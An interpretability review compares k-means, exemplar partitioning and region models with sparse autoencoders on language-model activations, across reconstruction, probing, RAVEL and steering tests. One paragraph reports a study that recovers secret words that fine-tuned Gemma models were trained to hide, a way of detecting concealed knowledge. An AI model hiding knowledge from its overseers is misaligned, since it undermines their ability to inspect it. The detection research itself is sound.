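If activations are sums of many features, a single k-means centroid should reconstruct them much less accurately than the dozens of active latents in a typical SAE. Researchers have compared k-means and SAEs on several language models by how well they reconstruct activations and how interpretable and useful their centroids and latents are.

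### Explained variance

In an informal experiment, a researcher ran k-means on the 512-dimensional activations of layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small model. The runs used about 4,000 and 16,000 clusters, to match the number of latents in public SAEs for those layers. K-means explained 72–87% of the variance. Standard SAEs did about as well, and better designs often exceeded 90%. When variance explained was plotted against the logarithm of L0, k-means (L0 = 1) and the SAEs fell roughly on one line.

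K-means looked stronger in the first version of this result, where it seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, a level that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. Most of the difference arose because that version defined explained variance differently for k-means and the SAEs. The figures above use the same definition for both.

Another researcher found a similar gap on GPT-2. K-means with 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance, roughly the same as an SAE with four active latents, while an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%. However, the 32-latent SAE requires a much longer code. A cluster label carries at most 11.6 bits, whereas the choice of which 32 latents are active can carry about 250 bits if the SAE also has 3,072 latents, before counting their activation values.

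The first researcher also tried k-means on random data and got 70–85%, but did not check the code. If random data score as high as activations, the result on activations means little. But the score depends heavily on the kind of random data. For Gaussian data that vary equally in p dimensions, rate–distortion theory, which describes how accurately a limited number of bits can represent a signal, limits the share of variance that K centroids can explain on new data to

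1 − K^(−2/p).

With 16,384 centroids and 512 dimensions, the limit is 3.7%, so either the random data had most of their variance in a few directions or the code contained a mistake. A useful control would be Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. Such data contain neither groups nor sparse features, so any advantage of k-means on the real activations would have to come from structure beyond the covariance.

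The same limit implies that Pythia-70M's activations either form tight groups or vary mostly along a few directions, since k-means could not otherwise explain so much of their variance. Outliers could also contribute. In many language models, the first token of a text has an activation with a far larger norm than the others, and a single centroid for those tokens can account for a large share of the variance.

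High explained variance does not show that an SAE has found the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations by adding together features drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present in each input. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

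| Frequency of the features | Explained variance | Features recovered by TopK | Features recovered by the other three designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | about 67% for the other three designs | 99.9% | almost none |
| Very unequal | 71% for all four designs | 43% | 7–9% |

In the second case, almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. Three designs thus reconstructed sums of features fairly well using directions that mostly did not match those features.

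K-means would do badly on the data with equal frequencies. Those data are close to Gaussian, with nearly equal variance in every direction, so the formula limits 3,200 centroids to about 15%. The k-means scores on Pythia-70M and GPT-2 are therefore evidence against activations being sums of many features of similar strength, though activations could still be sums in which a few features are much stronger than the rest.

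### Recognizing clusters from examples

A larger clustering experiment from 2026 used activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After subtracting the mean and scaling each activation to length one, the experimenter ran k-means with 64 clusters on a million activations, then repeatedly split each cluster in two to reach 2,048. Many clusters had an obvious theme, such as place names or verbs. Three of the smallest clusters contained the word "in": one after verbs, one in medical texts and one at the start of sentences.

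A language model then judged whether the clusters were coherent. In each trial, it compared the top 20 text snippets from a single cluster with a set of 20 snippets, each from a different cluster. It identified the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for real latents in the same test on an SAE with 65,536 latents.

The sampling could explain this difference. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 examples, so the top 20 were the best 0.01%. Each SAE latent had about 39 examples on average, so the top 20 were about half of them and included weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, the top 20 would be the best 0.4% of about 5,000 examples. A fairer comparison would draw examples at random from all members of a cluster and from all inputs that activate a latent.

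Even a fair comparison would not distinguish centroids from directions, since the examples for either can have something in common. Each of the three clusters for "in" combines the word with a context. An SAE could describe the medical cluster with one latent for "in" and another for medical text, and use each latent elsewhere.

### Exemplar partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a cheaper form of clustering that needs only one pass through the data:

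1. Subtract a fixed centre from each activation and scale the result to length one.
2. If the activation is close enough to an existing exemplar, add it to the region of the nearest one.
3. Otherwise, make it a new exemplar.
4. Stop when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplars.

The distance threshold determines the number of regions. Exemplars never move, because clusters built around moving averages tended to drift towards the overall mean and absorb most of the data. Each region also stores the average of its members. One set of 5,796 regions for Gemma 2 2B took 3.6 million tokens to build, compared with 4 billion for a public SAE with 16,384 latents.

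Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well a method can tell texts containing a concept from texts without it. For each of 500 concepts, Rumbelow used labelled examples to choose which region or latent would serve as the detector. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Use of the labels | Average score |
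|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | to fit a direction | 0.946 |
| Region average | to choose a region | 0.937 |
| Word counts | to fit a classifier | 0.931 |
| SAE latent | to choose a latent | 0.911 |
| Exemplar from the same set of regions | to choose a region | 0.832 |

The region averages beat the SAE latents even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents. However, the benchmark is not very demanding, since word counts also beat the latents. With only 226 regions, the averages still scored 0.889, although some of the 500 concepts must have shared a region. The score of 0.937 is the best of ten configurations, which slightly favours the method.

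The test scores a text by the highest cosine between any of its token activations and the region's average, regardless of which regions those tokens belong to, so it does not use the regions as groups. The result therefore supports treating centroids as directions for detecting concepts. Averages also do better than exemplars, which fits this reading because averaging reduces whatever differs between a region's members.

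Rumbelow also used the regions to find words that a model was hiding. Each of 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In 17 of them, the secret was among the four words closest to the average of some region that only the fine-tuned model's activations entered, but picking out that region from the candidates required knowing the secret. In 13 models, the secret appeared among the closest words for the two regions that gained the most activations.

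Region membership alone preserves less information. Rumbelow recorded what fraction of a text's tokens fell into each region and trained classifiers on these fractions to predict properties such as sentiment or programming language. Accuracy was 78.6% with 203 regions and about 87% with 20,295, compared with 95.9% for classifiers trained on the averaged activations. Rumbelow describes these results as 82% and 90.5% of the accuracy with averaged activations. But guessing gives about 50%, so the regions keep about 62% and 80% of the improvement over guessing.

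Rumbelow's reconstruction was the centre plus a variable multiple of the chosen region's direction, as in a top-1 SAE with equal encoder and decoder vectors. With 203 regions, it explained 53% of the variance.

The same code did poorly on RAVEL, a test of whether one can edit a single fact about an entity. The test swaps part of the code for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo" and checks whether, for example, the country changes while the language stays the same. The swaps changed the target attribute 6% of the time and preserved the others 49% of the time, for an average score of 0.28. On the same model, SAEs trained by Korznikov and colleagues scored about 0.73. Those SAEs had 73,728 latents, so the number of parts may explain some of the gap. But a code with one active region also has no separate part for the country, and two cities in the same region differ only in the size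 of their code.

Few SAE latents had a close counterpart among the regions. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that scored highest on each region's average with the 100 that most strongly activated each latent of a public SAE. Even with 20,295 regions, only 6.7% of the latents shared more than about half of their tokens with any region. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) matched about half of 510 clusters from Pythia-14M to SAE latents from Pythia-70M. However, they clustered tokens by how the model's attention heads respond to small changes in the training data, so their result does not concern centroids of activations.

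### Regions with their own subspaces

A centroid discards all differences between the members of a cluster. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, keep some of them. The team includes all three authors of the earlier semi-NMF study on groups of neurons. They model each activation in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the region's centroid, the ten columns of Wₖ span the main directions of variation within the region, and z gives the position along them. This resembles the local PCA that Budd and colleagues proved optimal for autoencoders that may treat each region separately. Shafran and colleagues start from k-means centroids and then fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions, to 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B.

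One region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Its centroid promotes words such as "Museum" and "Association" in the model's output, while directions within the region separate sports leagues from government committees. Other regions cover broad topics such as films. A concept often extends over several regions. For 61% of 670 regions, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme.

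Shafran and colleagues tested whether the centroids or the local directions affect the model's output, using a benchmark that includes RAVEL tasks and multiple-choice questions. They used labelled examples to select which parts of each dictionary to swap between inputs. The table gives accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, with the last column for DAS, a supervised method that learns its own directions for each task.

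| Information to change | SAE | Regions with subspaces | Centroids only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 71.7% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Position of the correct answer | 64.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

For facts about cities, the centroids alone did as well as the centroids and local directions together. For the position of the correct answer, accuracy fell by half without the local directions, so a pure clustering would miss that information.

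The comparison with the SAE is less reliable. Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions to the benchmark's own training examples but took the SAE scores from an earlier publication. Fitting to this data may have raised the regions' scores. It may also partly explain why centroids did well here while Rumbelow's 203 general-purpose regions did badly on RAVEL, although the two evaluations also score edits differently.

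Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each reconstruction people could interpret. Weighting each part by its length, they found that the interpretable share was 96% for regions and 29% for SAEs. The weighting favours regions because their reconstructions have only two parts, the centroid and the local offset, and the centroid includes whatever all activations have in common. A single interpretable centroid can therefore account for most of the score, whereas an SAE's score depends on many separate latents.

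### Small autoencoders as a clustering method

An SAE with very few latents can serve as a clustering method. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used such SAEs to classify the steps in language models' written reasoning. They averaged the activations within each of about 430,000 sentences and trained TopK SAEs with 5 to 50 latents, three of them active per sentence. A language model then described the category each latent represented, such as applying a known formula.

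They call this subspace clustering. The three active latents let a sentence belong to several categories, so the method lies between k-means and an ordinary SAE. With 15 latents, runs from five random seeds agreed well. On average, 93% of latents had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

That agreement may be less impressive than it looks, because Venhoff and colleagues also report that the decoder directions within an SAE were nearly parallel, with cosines close to 1. If this applies to the SAE with 15 latents, a latent could pass the threshold by matching almost any latent in the other run. The directions could be nearly parallel because the activations share a large component, like the one that inflated cosines between Pythia-160m centroids.

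Venhoff and colleagues took a base model and, at selected tokens, added a vector for the category whose SAE latent was most active. In two model pairs, this closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base model and a version trained to reason, compared with 20–28% when the category was chosen at random. They trained the vectors separately because the SAE's decoder directions explain variance but do not necessarily affect behaviour. The experiment is therefore evidence that the SAE classifies sentences usefully, but not that its decoder directions represent concepts. It also had no k-means baseline, so it does not show that the classifier had to be an SAE.

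### Partly random autoencoders

Good interpretability or probing scores are stronger evidence for an SAE's latents if random directions score badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some weights fixed at random values. In a milder version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

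| Version | Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | RAVEL score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In the interpretability test, a language model read a short description of a latent and predicted which texts activate it. Its accuracy was 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the version whose decoder stayed near its random start. At an L0 of 225, classifiers that could use only one latent reached an accuracy of 0.70 with either a random decoder or a fully trained SAE. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

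When the decoder is kept near its random start, its directions can still have a large learned component. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but turning it until its cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8 can raise its cosine with the feature to about 0.6. The fully random decoder and encoder are the stricter baselines. Full training clearly beats them on explained variance and RAVEL, but its advantage is much smaller on single-latent probing.

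On the same probing tasks and at the same layer, single regions from exemplar partitioning scored between 0.64 and 0.66, about the same as a random encoder or a single coordinate of the raw activation. Regions that are easy to label may therefore be no better than arbitrary coordinates at isolating a property.

### Groups or sums of features

These results fit two interpretations. The activations may form groups, where each activation is a centroid plus a small deviation and the model responds mainly to the group. Alternatively, each activation may be a sum of features with different strengths. Clustering can work in the second case too, because activations that share their strongest features lie close together. Rumbelow expects activations in a coarse region to share the strongest feature and finer regions to split according to weaker ones, with the number of regions multiplying at each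 step.

A small experiment by Rumbelow illustrates this. The prompts had the form "40 (blue) red", with two different colours out of three, and the activations came from the last token. At a coarse threshold, the 300 prompts formed three regions, one for each final colour. At a finer threshold, they formed six, one for each ordered pair. No region represented the bracketed colour alone, but at the coarse threshold each prompt's second-nearest region was always the one for its bracketed colour. Adding a strong component for the final colour to a weaker one for the bracketed colour would produce this pattern, but so could six separate groups that happened to be arranged this way.

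Leaving out one pair would be a stricter test. If each activation is a part for the final colour plus a part for the bracketed colour, the average for the missing pair follows from the other five:

(blue) red = (yellow) red − (yellow) blue + (red) blue − (red) yellow + (blue) yellow.

On the right side of the formula, the final-colour parts cancel except for red, and the bracketed parts cancel except for blue. K-means trained on the five remaining pairs has no centroid for the missing pair, so it must assign that pair's prompts to a neighbouring one, such as (yellow) red. If the formula comes much closer to the true average than any centroid does, the two colours combine additively. If the formula fails, the model represents at least some pairs in a way specific to the pair. The corresponding test for an SAE is whether it can reconstruct the missing pair with latents it learned from the others.

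The sizes of a latent's activations provide further evidence of whether it acts as a centroid or represents a feature that varies in strength. A varying feature should produce a wide range of sizes, while a centroid should produce nearly the same size on all its inputs. Constant sizes are not enough to identify a centroid, because on/off features and inputs scaled to length one can also produce them. One would also have to check whether the latent fires together with many others.

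In the Pythia-70M experiment, using the centroids as the directions of a top-1 SAE, with sizes that could vary, gave only a slightly better fit than k-means. This is weak evidence that the clusters are not stretched in the directions of their centroids. The comparison barely tests variation in other directions, because changing the size moves the reconstruction along only one of 512 dimensions.

### Replacing an activation or adding a direction

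Interventions can test the two readings more directly. In the Qwen experiment, the experimenter replaced the activation of a prompt's last token with a cluster's centroid, rescaled to keep the original distance from the mean. For a prompt ending in "import java", the model normally continued with a Java library such as ".io.InputStream". With the centroid of a cluster for "org" in import statements, it continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", as if the prompt had ended in "org". In the other example, the prompt stopped mid-sentence after "was", and the model began a new sentence when given the centroid for full stops at the ends of sentences.

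These two examples have no controls. They show that a centroid can stand in for a typical member of its cluster, but the activation of a real "org" token would probably have had the same effect. Replacement also removes everything else in the original activation. The model can still attend to earlier tokens, which may keep the text on topic, so a fluent continuation does not show that the centroid preserved the topic.

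Shafran and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They either moved activations part or all of the way towards a centroid or added a multiple of an SAE latent's decoder direction. They tried 15 strengths for each of 250 centroids or latents per setting, and a language model rated the resulting text for fluency and how well it expressed the concept. The median score for centroids was roughly double that for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and about a third higher on Llama 3.1 8B, though not at every layer. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

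The comparison changes the vector and the method of applying it at the same time. The prompt was always "I think that", which contains almost no information for an intervention to erase. Moving most of the way to a centroid therefore does little damage in this test, though it could erase important information from a longer prompt.

A more informative experiment would take prompts whose last activation encodes several known properties, and test both centroids and decoder directions by adding them to that activation and by replacing it with them. If activations are sums of feature directions, adding a suitable direction should change one property and leave the others intact, and the effect should grow steadily with the size of the addition. Replacing the activation should erase the other properties at that token, whichever vector is used. If the model's behaviour instead depends on which cluster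 the activation belongs to, a small addition should have little effect until the activation crosses into another cluster's region, where the behaviour should change abruptly.
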